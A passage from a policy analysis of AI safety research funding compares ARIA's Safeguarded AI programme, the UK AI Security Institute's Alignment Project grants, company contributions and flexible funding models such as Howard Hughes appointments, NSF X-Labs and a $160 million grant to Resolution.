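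The argument also depends on developers believing that an accident with mainstream AI is fairly likely. Dalrymple assumed a 50% chance, choosing that number as the least confident one rather than as an estimate. With his other assumptions unchanged, a developer gains by breaking the agreement if the chance is below about 34%. A better-run power grid is unlikely to convince a company that has invested billions in mainstream AI that the risk is that high. The consensus was always the most speculative of the programme's aims, and Ammann was right to stop relying on it.

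Dalrymple had also set out to refute three sceptical claims: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that training AI to meet such a specification would cost too much to compete, and that nobody would use the result. The tooling work still addresses the first claim, but the cancelled award was the main test of the second. Progress in general-purpose models may make the second claim irrelevant, but ARIA no longer has a team assigned to find out.

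### What a proof can promise

A certificate proves something about a model of the grid. Suppose it limits the chance of disaster to 1 in 10,000, but engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. If it does, the proof guarantees nothing, so they can only say that the overall risk is below about 1.01%. That limit is about 100 times the certified figure, and a better proof would hardly lower it. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes a related comparison with the models that structural engineers use to estimate what a bridge can bear, and notes that the hopes for guaranteed safety go far beyond those methods.

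Dalrymple addresses much of this in his thesis. Human experts would audit the model, and the proof would have to hold for a class of possible models instead of one best guess. Once the system was running, monitors would compare incoming data with the model and raise an alarm if the two diverged. These precautions would reduce a 1% chance of a serious omission. But a monitor can only detect changes in what it measures, and experts can overlook the same thing when they audit a model as when they write it.

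He also limited the first applications to problems that scientists already understand and that stay predictable despite small disturbances. A power grid plausibly qualifies, but his list of candidates also included weather prediction, epidemics and research planning, which fit those criteria poorly. The most ambitious goal in the first call for proposals was broader still, a combined model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. Nothing the programme has produced makes that look achievable by 2027 or soon after.

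Dalrymple had weakened the programme's promise before the cancellation. The first thesis was subtitled "constructing guaranteed safety", but by August 2024 the subtitle was "constructing safety by design". In the same revision, he widened the machine learning work to include estimates that become correct only in the limit, as computing power grows, provided they were paired with adversarial training. This was a reasonable technical choice, but it allowed results that are not proofs.

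The promise is much easier to keep in cybersecurity. A firewall is software, so its code determines most of what it does, and engineers don't have to model the weather or the people around it. DARPA's HACMS programme set a precedent by using formally verified software on real machines, including a helicopter that can carry a crew, and the software withstood sustained attempts to break in. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. The main obstacle was the human labour that proofs required, which AI can now reduce. Ammann's plan is therefore more credible than the original one, but success with firewalls would be only weak evidence that a gatekeeper could control an AI system that acts in the physical world.

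### The funded teams and their results

The theory money went mostly to mathematicians and computer scientists who study programming languages, probability and verification. Of the first 18 theory projects on ARIA's list, six have "category" or a related word in their titles. Category theory is a branch of abstract mathematics about how structures fit together, and the programme uses it to combine different kinds of model. Vanessa Kosoy's project on learning-theoretic AI safety is the clearest example on the list of an existing AI safety agenda. Other parts of the programme funded software developers, social scientists and companies. ARIA's earmark therefore probably took few people away from interpretability or evaluation and mainly displaced other work in mathematics and computer science.

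It is less clear how many of the theorists changed direction. Nine of the 18 projects have a leader whose earlier work Dalrymple had cited in the original thesis, including papers on string diagrams, Petri nets and checking neural networks. These leaders were already developing the ideas that the programme set out to fund, much like the scientists who apply to targeted NIH calls. ARIA tried to address this by requiring theory applicants to explain how and why their problem differed from what they would have studied without its money. That is the right question, and NSF's four compulsory sections and most of the other calls described so far did not include it. ARIA would still need to check the answers against the applicants' later papers.

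By late 2026 the programme had produced theory, prototypes and preparatory work, but no published demonstration of a complete gatekeeper. Ammann's reading list includes an April 2026 paper by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead two of the theory projects. The paper is about combining proofs that parts of a system are stable into a proof about the whole, which matters because nobody can verify a national grid in one piece. For the programme's applied work, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described and identified promising uses for the approach. The team is now working with industrial partners, but ARIA has not yet reported any savings or better deliveries.

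The cancellation also affected the programme's software tools, because the machine learning organisation was supposed to approve their requirements in May 2026 and take over their maintenance in late 2027. The organisation was never created, and Ammann lists long-term maintenance among the programme's unanswered questions. Unless someone else takes over maintenance, software that cost more than £14 million could be out of date soon after the grants end.

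The cybersecurity work has barely begun. The first call closed on 1 July 2026, and ARIA still promised on its programme funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, to announce the winners "in the coming months". ARIA has since accepted further applications on a rolling basis. It plans to give three to six teams between £2.5 million and £3.5 million each, according to its *Funding opportunities*. The next cut-off was 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, so teams from that round will have little more than a year before the programme ends.

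These teams will work in eight-week sprints, and an independent red team will attack their work in each one, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay that presents the programme's case. Dalrymple complained in his original thesis that red-teaming gives very little assurance about anything the attackers didn't try. Red-teaming is more useful alongside a proof, because attackers can look for false assumptions in the proof. It will also give ARIA a result that outsiders can understand, which NSF's test of success does not provide.

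### A director who could change the plan

ARIA corrected its earmark quickly. Dalrymple gave up the largest award in his programme because the evidence had changed, before a new organisation had hired staff who would have fought to keep it. A civil servant bound by a published plan might have chosen the best of several bids and spent £18 million on skills that AI companies were about to develop anyway. By contrast, Portland's officials did not reconsider their choice of a rail line when the forecasts got worse, and NIAID kept biodefence among its main aims for more than 20 years.

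Discretion worked here partly because ARIA had reserved the right to fund nobody, split the work into phases and scheduled a go/no-go review after the software teams' first 12 months. It also helped that the chief technology officer was willing to ask an awkward question. Otherwise, Dalrymple might have completed the selection, even if he then rejected everyone.

The people who reconsidered the spending were all insiders. Dalrymple had devoted years to the approach, and Ammann had worked on the programme since before it began. In the interview, ARIA said its "conviction in the vision" was unchanged. Neither the interview nor the new thesis discusses spending the money on AI control, interpretability or anything else outside formal methods. When AI turned out to be more capable and more widely available than expected, and international agreement less likely, the programme gave new reasons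 for funding the same approach.

The new reasons may still be good. Verification becomes more useful as proofs become easier to produce, and AI makes cyberattacks easier, which increases the need for secure software. But Dalrymple's reason for cancelling the £18 million also applies to the tooling. If AI agents can write software faster than teams of people, they may soon be able to build much of the toolkit without ARIA's help. Dalrymple expects AI companies to want the tools as training material, so they have a reason to build similar ones themselves. ARIA's best answer is that a company would have less interest in keeping its tools open and making them work for its rivals. This is plausible, but ARIA has not published a comparison of what the tooling money would achieve with what would happen without it.

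A director with discretion over funding is therefore better placed to correct an outdated plan than an outdated approach. The director knows the work well enough to see that part of it has become unnecessary, but is also the person least likely to conclude that the whole approach has. ARIA could leave directors free to move money within their programmes, while a small panel with no stake in the method decides each year whether the unspent money should go to a different method. The director would need to write down conditions for the panel to use at the start, such as the level of AI capability at which specialised training would no longer be worth funding. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis stated its hypotheses more clearly than most funding documents do, but it did not say what ARIA would do with the money if they turned out to be false.

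## The UK AI Security Institute's grants: many approaches within a published list of questions

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests advanced AI models, chose a problem and left the method open, whereas ARIA chose a method and then looked for people to develop it. UK AISI's Alignment Project funds research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and on AI control. The two questions in its *Our priority research areas* are how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Applicants could answer either question with a mathematical proof, an experiment on language models or a theory of economic incentives. The project opened in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, a little under half the size of Safeguarded AI.

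### Who wrote the questions

The institute wrote its own research agenda and arranged it by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that specialists could go straight to the questions in their field. The disciplines include complexity theory, cryptography, economics, game theory and cognitive science. Under *Cognitive Science*, for example, the institute wanted ways to collect people's ratings of models' answers with fewer errors from the raters' limited attention, biases and moral blind spots. Developers use these ratings to train models. Under *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, the institute wanted tests for models that might be trying to deceive the tester.

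In a forum post introducing the agenda, UK AISI said it had deliberately focused on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. This is the usual argument for an earmark. The institute's alignment team had argued in its own earlier agenda that researchers who can't tell which problems matter most tend to pick the ones that are theoretically appealing or easy to test. The team proposed splitting alignment into smaller problems that different specialists could work on at the same time.

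The list also reflects the interests of the people who wrote it. Many of the alignment questions concern scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check) and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can spot the flaws. According to the forum post, these questions are more detailed because the institute's own teams and collaborators work on them, and readers should not take the extra detail as a sign of importance. Applicants may have done so anyway. They can also show more easily that a proposal is relevant when the funder has already spelled out the question, so the agenda probably steered some people towards subjects the institute was already studying.

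Applicants could propose projects outside the list, and the institute suggested they look at similar lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control. They still had to name the part of the institute's agenda that their project fitted best.

Seven outside advisers guide the project. UK AISI quotes two of them, the computer scientists Andrea Lincoln and Shafi Goldwasser, praising the project for seeking provable guarantees, which is close to what ARIA wants. The others include a psychologist and the head of Redwood Research, so the board doesn't represent a single method.

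### What the first round funded

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The 60 projects come from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Awards generally range from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average award would be £450,000.

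The five projects in the table give some idea of the range, but they are not a representative sample of the 60. The institute picked the first three to illustrate the range, and the other two come from *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, an announcement by Stanford's management science and engineering department.

| Field | Leaders | What the project will do |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | LawZero, a non-profit | Build a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them |
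| Economics | Dirk Bergemann (Yale) and Stephen Morris (MIT) | Study how rules, incentives and control over what an AI system remembers could shape its behaviour |
| Optimisation | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli (Stanford) | Test a training method whose results should be easier to predict |
| Mathematical modelling | Ben Van Roy (Stanford) | Model how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system |
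| Statistics | John Duchi, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari (Stanford) | Work out what data would let AI agents reflect people's honest preferences |

These projects have little in common with the robots and power grids that dominated NSF's first round. Bergemann and Morris would have had trouble completing NSF's required Safety Plan, and ARIA's technical calls would have excluded most of the other work too. Naming a problem seems to have let in a wider range of researchers than naming a method or form of evidence.

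It is less clear how far the winners had to change direction. Bergemann and Morris are applying tools they already use to a new subject. Silverstein had already helped to develop the training method that her project will test at a larger scale. The project will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. The institute's guidance for applicants has no equivalent of NSF's rule against such projects. Silverstein and Ganguli will also test whether predictable training helps to steer models towards aligned behaviour, but if it doesn't, public money will have funded a better way to train AI without that benefit.

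The institute could measure much of this itself. Each applicant named a part of the agenda and listed up to five earlier pieces of relevant work, so the institute could count how many winners were new to alignment and how many parts of the agenda received no award. It gave neither figure in its announcement. The 41 shortlisted teams that missed out would be a good comparison group, since they came close to winning and also spent weeks developing their proposals.

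The award to LawZero posed a potential conflict of interest because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is also one of the project's seven advisers. The institute said it would take conflicts of interest into account throughout the assessment, and it gave the final review to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Nothing suggests that Bengio influenced the decision. However, the institute used LawZero as its first example of a winning project without mentioning his advisory role, and it would have been better to explain how it had kept the two roles apart.

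### An open invitation with conditions

In the UK government's listing, *The Alignment Project*, the institute welcomed people "just beginning to explore" the subject and experts who might never have considered it.

The terms were less welcoming to newcomers. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a document of answers to applicants, UK AISI said that people without evidence of successful work in the field were less likely to win funding. It would not pay for training, because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already. It recommended projects of 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months where the institute itself was the direct funder. Like most of the funders Myers knew of, the Alignment Project offers little funding for researchers to move into a new field.

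The programme does help newcomers by pairing each shortlisted team with a "research sponsor", an institute researcher who can explain the field and comment on the team's plans. Alnor linked experience of a topic to highly cited work, and a sponsor gives an economist or statistician new to the field an easy way to borrow that experience.

The schedule also made it harder to bring new people into the field. The institute wanted work to begin about two weeks after a team signed its agreement, and one applicant objected that nobody could recruit a researcher in that time. The institute replied that teams could allow for recruitment in their timetables, and said it would not reject a strong proposal for this reason alone. But a laboratory can most easily staff a short grant with people it already employs. If most teams did that, other projects in economics, statistics and computer science lost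 researchers, much as ordinary bacteriology may have lost people to biodefence.

### What a 7.5% success rate may reward

Sixty awards from just over 800 applications is a success rate of about 7.5%. Competition this tough probably favours applicants who promise a lot, but this is an inference from how competitions work, because the projects are too new for anyone to have compared what applicants promised with the results.

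Suppose the quality of proposals averages 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10. Reviewers' scores contain errors with the same spread, partly because some teams describe their work more attractively than others. If both quality and errors follow a bell curve and the funder accepts the top half, the winners' average quality is about 56, but their scores overstate it by about 6 points on average. If the funder accepts only the top 7.5%, average quality rises to about 63, but the scores overstate it by about 13. Eliasson and Fosgerau found the same pattern in simulations of Swedish roads and railways.

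An attractive description would have helped most in the first stage of the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave applicants 500 words to explain the problem and their solution, 500 for what they would deliver and when, and 200 for the budget. The timetable allowed the institute about a week to assess all the proposals. Each proposal had to pass on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the team's ability to deliver. To count as innovative, it had to "go beyond incremental improvements to existing work", which would make it hard for a team that honestly expected a modest advance to pass.

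The second stage may have corrected some of this. About 60% of the shortlisted teams won, so they had less need to outdo each other. Each team also had three or four weeks with a sponsor who could challenge an unrealistic plan. The institute kept sponsors off the final panel because it worried that they would favour teams they had helped. But sponsors also helped applicants sharpen their "theory of change", the account of how the research would make AI safer, and this could make a pitch more persuasive without making it more accurate.

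The payment terms give teams a reason to agree only to milestones they are sure to meet. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after a team reports on its milestones, and a team that can't finish may lose its funding or have to return part of it. Teams can still describe their ultimate goals in grand terms. At the end, the institute checks whether the team achieved the agreed outcomes. The team and its sponsor settle those outcomes after the first pitch, so a project could pass the check and still fall well short of the pitch that got it shortlisted. Comparing the results with the original 500-word statement as well would show how much the competition had led the team to exaggerate.

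The roughly 740 unsuccessful applications may also have had an effect, as Mancuso and Broström think happened in Sweden. If even one in ten of the Alignment Project's unsuccessful teams now does some alignment research, that is more teams than the project funded. But many may have been doing it already, and the institute gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback, which will have made it harder for them to improve their ideas.

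### Money from AI companies

The fund's backers include four companies that develop AI models or sell the computing power to run them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic were among its first backers, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. The other backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies, several philanthropies, ARIA, and UK Research and Innovation, which oversees Britain's main research councils.

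OpenAI is the only one of the four companies whose contribution has been published. It gave $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. That is 21% of the £27 million fund and nearly half of the £12 million added after its launch, enough for about 12 projects at the average award. AWS and Anthropic contribute computing resources, as Transformer reported at the launch. Without a breakdown, it is impossible to say how much of the fund is public money.

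OpenAI says that its gift did not influence the selection and only let the institute fund more of the proposals that reviewers had already approved. This is plausible, because OpenAI joined after the institute had set the questions and drawn up the shortlist. But the rules let each funder review applications and score them by its own criteria, so a company that joined at the start could have favoured the projects it liked. The institute has not said whether any company did so.

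Companies could also have influenced the fund through its advisers and its agenda. Zico Kolter, another adviser, sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. The institute also referred applicants to the research lists of two AI companies. This is unsurprising in a field where companies employ so many of the experts, and the theoretical subjects on the agenda don't look like a company's priorities.

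None of the announcements contains evidence on whether public money has added to company spending on safety or replaced it. The fund is probably too small to have changed what the largest companies spend on their own safety teams. OpenAI describes a division of labour in which companies do the research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders explore theories that may matter if today's methods stop working. If companies would never have paid for work on those theories, the public money adds to total spending. Public money is more likely to replace company spending on scalable oversight, because a company that sells AI agents has commercial reasons to learn how to supervise them.

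OpenAI's $7.5 million gift might also have replaced grants the company would otherwise have given directly to outside researchers. If so, independent research has gained no money, but a government institute now chooses the projects instead of OpenAI. That could be an improvement, since researchers may find it easier to criticise a company that doesn't choose who receives its money.

Companies still make their own grants. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). These credits are a narrow earmark, because researchers can't use them to hire a student or run experiments on a rival's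 service. Finding out whether public funds replace company grants would require comparing each company's total outside giving before and after it joined the Alignment Project.

### Two smaller schemes and a change of name

The institute's first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, was based on a very different idea of safety. The institute announced it at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, to study what happens when hospitals, banks, courts and other institutions come to depend on AI. The scheme received over 300 applications and made 20 awards of up to £200,000, or at most £4 million in total, according to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. Under 7% of applications succeeded, an even lower rate than the Alignment Project's. The table sorts the projects mainly by their titles, so some could fit in more than one row.

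| Subject | Projects |
|---|---|
| AI in finance, health care, law, vehicles and hazardous industries | 5 |
| Workers and public services | 3 |
| Interaction among AI agents | 3 |
| Disinformation and the reliability of information | 2 |
| Privacy | 2 |
| Security of AI agents and infrastructure | 2 |
| Accountability and learning from incidents | 2 |
| How AI should make hard choices | 1 |

The two schemes also divided decisions differently between the institute and outsiders. For the systemic grants, more than 150 outside reviewers drew up the shortlist, an expert panel assessed it, and the institute made the final selection. In the Alignment Project, the institute's own researchers reviewed the first-stage proposals and an independent panel judged the finalists. This order gives the institute more influence over the range of subjects, because most proposals are rejected before the panel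 sees them.

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), by the technology trade association techUK, describes a stronger focus on security risks, including those to national security. Meyer (2025) reported in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that the institute would no longer focus on social issues such as bias and the spread of disinformation.

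The systemic grants continued after the change, and all 20 projects were in progress in mid-2025, including the two on disinformation. One of those two, at the Alan Turing Institute, is about disinformation during security incidents and the risk of public disorder, so it fits both the old remit and the new one. A project on how biased AI affects job applicants would be harder to fit to the new remit, and researchers in that area would now need to look elsewhere for money.

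The institute opened its next scheme, the Challenge Fund, on 5 March 2025, a few weeks after the change of name. It offered between £50,000 and £200,000 per project for work on four security problems, including criminal misuse of AI and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. According to UK AISI's *Grants* page, the research had to be work that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is the right condition for any earmark, but every applicant has a reason to claim to meet it. The Alignment Project has a weaker version, which asks applicants to explain why they need the money as part of a 200-word budget statement.

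The institute encouraged unsuccessful applicants to both earlier schemes to apply to the Alignment Project, and said they could use their previous applications. A good idea that narrowly lost deserves another chance, but the three schemes are supposed to cover different subjects. If a team can enter the same project as systemic safety one year and alignment the next, the labels are loose enough for teams to relabel their work easily.

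Research on how AI agents interact has continued to attract funding after the systemic grants. In June 2026, ARIA and Google DeepMind backed a $10 million call on multi-agent safety. Kraprayoon's memo listed this subject among those that companies neglect, but Google DeepMind's support suggests that at least one company is willing to help pay for it, although it may prefer to share the cost.

### The second round

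When the government announced the first 60 awards in February 2026, it said a second round would open that summer. UK AISI now says on its *The Alignment Project* web page that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to run other grant schemes for academics. It has not published terms for a second round or explained the change.

This matters most to the people the project was designed to attract. The institute had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for a later round, and some may have spent months doing so. Winners with two-year projects will need new funding around the beginning of 2028. Established alignment researchers can apply to Coefficient Giving and other donors who already know their work. An economist or statistician new to the subject has fewer such contacts and may return to their previous field, as winners of thematic grants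 in Britain tended to do.

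## Flexible funding: what researchers do when they can choose the topic

UK AISI wrote the research questions itself and let applicants choose the method. Some other funders pick researchers and trust them to find good problems. The best evidence on how researchers use this freedom comes from American biology, where a private institute and the NIH have funded similar scientists on very different terms.

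### Two ways to fund a biologist

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and strongly advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. The NIH gave him the grant, and he put nearly all his effort into the third project. It worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the research it led to.

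*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tells this story because Capecchi took a risk that his funding terms discouraged. He expected to lose his grant if the early experiments failed. The paper compares the NIH's standard grant with the investigator programme of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a non-profit research organisation, to find out whether scientists take more such risks when their funding terms allow it.

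| | NIH standard grant | Howard Hughes appointment |
|---|---|---|
| What it pays for | A project with defined deliverables | A scientist, who can switch projects at any time |
| Usual length | Three to five years | Five years, typically renewed at least once |
| First renewal | As strict as any other | Lenient |
| If renewal fails | The money stops | Two more years of funding to wind down |
| Feedback | Comments of uneven quality | Detailed advice from eminent scientists |

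The institute was lenient in practice when it first renewed appointments. A scientist's publications had no measurable effect on the first renewal, but they clearly affected the second.

The institute appoints top scientists, so a fair comparison group must also be strong. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields but still depended on grants from the NIH and other funders. From each scientist's record, they estimated *p*, the chance that the institute would appoint someone with that record. They dropped 49 people who had no counterpart in the other group, then gave each remaining prize-winner a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*). A prize-winner with a 50% chance of appointment therefore counts nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. Finally, they compared how much each group's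 output changed after the appointments, which removes any fixed difference in talent between the groups.

By this method, a Howard Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, of papers among the most cited 5% by 55%, and of papers among the most cited 1% by 97%. Investigators also published about a third more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. Their subjects changed somewhat. Of the keywords on their later papers, 8.5% had also appeared on their earlier ones, compared with 10.4% for the prize-winners.

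The two groups published at much the same rate for the first three years after the appointments, and the investigators began to publish more only after four or five. DARPA's AI Forge awards and most Alignment Project grants would end before a benefit like this appeared.

### Does the institute just pick unusual people?

Azoulay and colleagues argue that the appointments changed what scientists did, and that the panel of eminent scientists didn't just pick people who would have done important work on NIH money anyway. The weighted groups were on similar paths before the appointments, and a panel that only picked winners would not have picked people who went on to fail more often. Adventurous scientists also couldn't apply on their own, because universities nominate the candidates and can put forward very few.

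This answers the simple version of the objection but not a subtler one, as the researchers concede. A panel might be good at recognising people who are about to take bigger risks, and such people would produce more hits and more failures under any funding terms. Data on the runners-up would have helped settle this, but the researchers didn't have it. The 97% is probably too high an estimate of the effect of the funding terms alone.

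The institute's generous research budgets are another complication. Per dollar, its investigators published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists did. They also applied for standard NIH grants only about 60% as often as the prize-winners, and their NIH funding was about a third lower than it would otherwise have been. Some of the institute's money therefore replaced public money, as also happens with earmarked grants, and the NIH could then give that public money to someone else.

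The study's main limitation for a funder deciding whether to earmark is that both groups chose their own topics. The NIH's standard grant is a responsive-mode grant, so the study compares scientists who had a lot of freedom with scientists who had somewhat less. It suggests that holding scientists to a plan they wrote themselves prevents some important discoveries. Holding them to a topic that someone else chose might prevent more, but the study didn't test that.

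### What professors say they would do

A Howard Hughes appointment combines money, time, freedom and advice, so it can't show which of them matters. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) varied the first two separately. It asked 4,175 professors at about 150 American institutions to imagine receiving a grant that they could spend on any research. A computer set the grant's size at random, from $100,000 to $2 million, and its length, from two to ten years. Each professor picked from a list of five the two most important changes the grant would allow. The last two columns of the table convert the published estimates into the effect of doubling the grant's size or length, in percentage points.

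| Change | Professors choosing it | Effect of twice the money | Effect of twice the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge ongoing projects | 61% | +1.8 | +1.2 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Work faster | 36% | −1.7 | −3.9 |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | −0.2 | +1.2 |

After correcting for the number of tests, only three of these effects are statistically reliable: the two on speed and the effect of money on enlarging ongoing projects. All of them are small. Even with unrestricted funding, most professors would do more of what they were already doing, and a bigger grant makes this slightly more likely. One explanation Myers and Tham offer is that a new line of work needs things that are hard to buy, such as the right postdoctoral researcher.

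Longer grants did make tenured professors more willing to take risks. Doubling the grant length raised their chance of choosing riskier projects by about 7 percentage points more than it did for professors without tenure, who may face a career review before a long grant produces results. This fits the Howard Hughes result, since most Howard Hughes investigators had tenure or were close to it.

Professors cared much more about money than time. Myers and Tham summarise their preferences with the formula

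value of a grant = (amount)^0.77 × (years)^0.23,

so $782,000 over three and a half years is worth about as much to the average professor as $725,000 over four and a half. An extra year is worth only about $57,000. When the NIH introduced a grant that lasted roughly 30% longer but paid 10% to 20% less, some scientists welcomed the stability and others feared having to lay people off.

These answers come from the 3% of professors who completed the survey. The question was hypothetical, so they could tick "riskier" without having to do riskier work. If anything, that should have led them to overstate their interest in risky or new research, which makes the low figure for new directions more believable.

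### X-Labs: free teams, fixed topics

NSF is now trying to give teams some of the freedom that the Howard Hughes Medical Institute gives individuals. In December 2025 NSF announced Tech Labs, which it later renamed X-Labs, to support full-time teams with "operational autonomy". A few months earlier, the policy analyst Caleb Watney had proposed funding 25 organisations called X-Labs at $10 million to $50 million a year each for seven years. He told APS News (2026) that having to think about their next grant every year or two pushes scientists towards short-term, incremental work.

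In May 2026 NSF committed $1.5 billion over ten years to its X-Labs initiative. Selected teams first receive up to $1.5 million for nine months of planning, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. Teams that NSF keeps after this phase can receive up to $50 million a year. The budget averages $150 million a year, which would support only three teams at that maximum. According to ExecutiveGov, teams control their own staffing, intellectual property, partnerships and spending. NSF expects them to make decisions "in days not weeks" and pays them as they reach milestones.

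X-Labs winners don't choose the subject, however. NSF has set five topics, none of which is AI safety. Two have the titles "Computation at the Limit of Physics" and "From Sequence to Function", and the other three are quantum systems, AI for physical systems, and scientific instruments for sensing and imaging. NSF officials said they would choose areas in which the United States must "retain or regain technical dominance", according to AIP's FYI, a science policy news service. X-Labs is therefore a set of targeted calls with unusually loose terms for the winners. NSF gives the people doing the research discretion similar to what ARIA gave its programme director within a fixed approach.

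On 7 December 2026, NSF announced that it intended to make planning awards to seven teams, all building scientific instruments. One team, run by the non-profit Convergent Research, wants to map proteins and sugars directly inside tissue. NSF requires X-Labs to be institutionally independent, although it lists another team under the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

No team has received a main award yet, so it is too early to look for results. The planning phase could encourage the exaggeration that flexible funding is supposed to reduce. NSF's early plan was to keep one or two teams per topic. If it sticks to that, at least five of the seven teams will have spent nine months building an organisation that NSF then declines to fund, and all seven have a strong reason to promise a lot before NSF decides.

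### A $160 million grant to an alignment charity

Private donors can go further and let the recipient choose the topic. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving awarded $160 million to Resolution, a non-profit founded a month earlier under the name Sequent. Alexander Berger, the donor's chief executive, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, this grant to one organisation is more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding and about twice that of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

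Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on successful hiring and the work's computing needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other groups. The announcement doesn't tie any of the money to a research result, and Resolution says it will either make progress on alignment or find evidence of why alignment is hard. Like the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, Coefficient Giving seems willing to fund honest work that fails.

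Resolution plans to give a handful of research directors substantial control over their own areas, and says the final mix of research will depend on who joins. If one line of work fails, Resolution can presumably move people to another without applying for permission.

But its founders had settled the general direction before they announced the grant. They want principled reasons to expect that an AI system which behaves well in training will also behave well in situations nobody can control. They plan to find those reasons by combining theory with experiments and automating much of the research. The areas they list include scalable oversight, game theory and the theory of how neural networks learn. A group that wanted to build monitors for untrustworthy models, or to test the latest chatbots for dangerous abilities, would not obviously fit this agenda.

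The conditional $52 million also creates an incentive to do heavily automated research, because it rewards growth in staff and computing. If the directors decided that the best use of the next three years was to have 15 people think hard about definitions, they might have to forgo much of that money. This is a weak earmark, and a reasonable one, since the donor would not want to pay for idle computers.

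The grant has already moved people. The founders include Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, and other members of the alignment team that ran the Alignment Project, along with researchers from Timaeus, a smaller non-profit. UK AISI no longer expects to run a similar programme, and losing some of the people behind the first one must have made another harder to run. Resolution admits that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may make the shortage worse. Earmarked biodefence money may have drawn bacteriologists away from their old subjects in much the same way. How many researchers a grant draws away from other work depends on how much it can pay and how few people can do the work, whether or not the funder names a topic.

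### What flexibility costs

When a grant has no deliverables, someone has to judge whether the recipient used it well. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute has its investigators submit their five best papers and a short plan, then defend them before a panel of leading scientists. Azoulay and colleagues warn that these reviews take a lot of the panelists' time and might work less well on a larger scale. They add that the NIH has to spread its money across many institutions and can more easily defend to Congress impersonal decisions about projects than decisions about people.

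Resolution starts with a single funder, Coefficient Giving, which is therefore the only judge of its work. If Resolution reports in three years that alignment is harder than people hoped, Coefficient Giving will need to work out whether that is a real discovery or an excuse. A private donor can live with this uncertainty much more easily than a minister who has to explain £100 million of spending to a parliamentary committee. On the other hand, researchers who win money on their record have less reason to exaggerate the merits of a particular project, because the funder isn't choosing between projects.

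Judging people by their record favours established researchers. In the Howard Hughes data, each paper in the most cited 1% that a scientist had published as head of a laboratory raised the chance of appointment by about 3 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 16%. The selection did not always favour the usual candidates, since women's chances were about 12 points higher than those of men with similar records. But a young researcher with a good idea and no famous papers would do badly. Resolution does not currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and concedes that this could harm their prospects. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. It could probably move that quickly only because the people involved were well known.

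Letting researchers choose their topics also does little to encourage work they don't want to do. Only 17% of the professors in Myers and Tham's survey put accuracy or reliability among their top two uses of a grant, and neither more money nor more time reliably changed this. Myers and Tham conclude that scientists neglect such work because their fields don't reward it, not because they lack the money. If so, a funder who wants safety experiments replicated will probably have to request that work specifically. Safety research may also narrow without a government call directing it. Resolution's founders believe this has happened at AI companies, where they see too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental.

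### Choosing people also chooses topics

A funder who picks researchers without naming a topic has often picked the topic too, because a researcher's past papers are a good guide to their next ones. Changing subject is expensive, as Myers's estimates for biomedical scientists showed, and most professors in the survey would use unrestricted money to expand their existing work.

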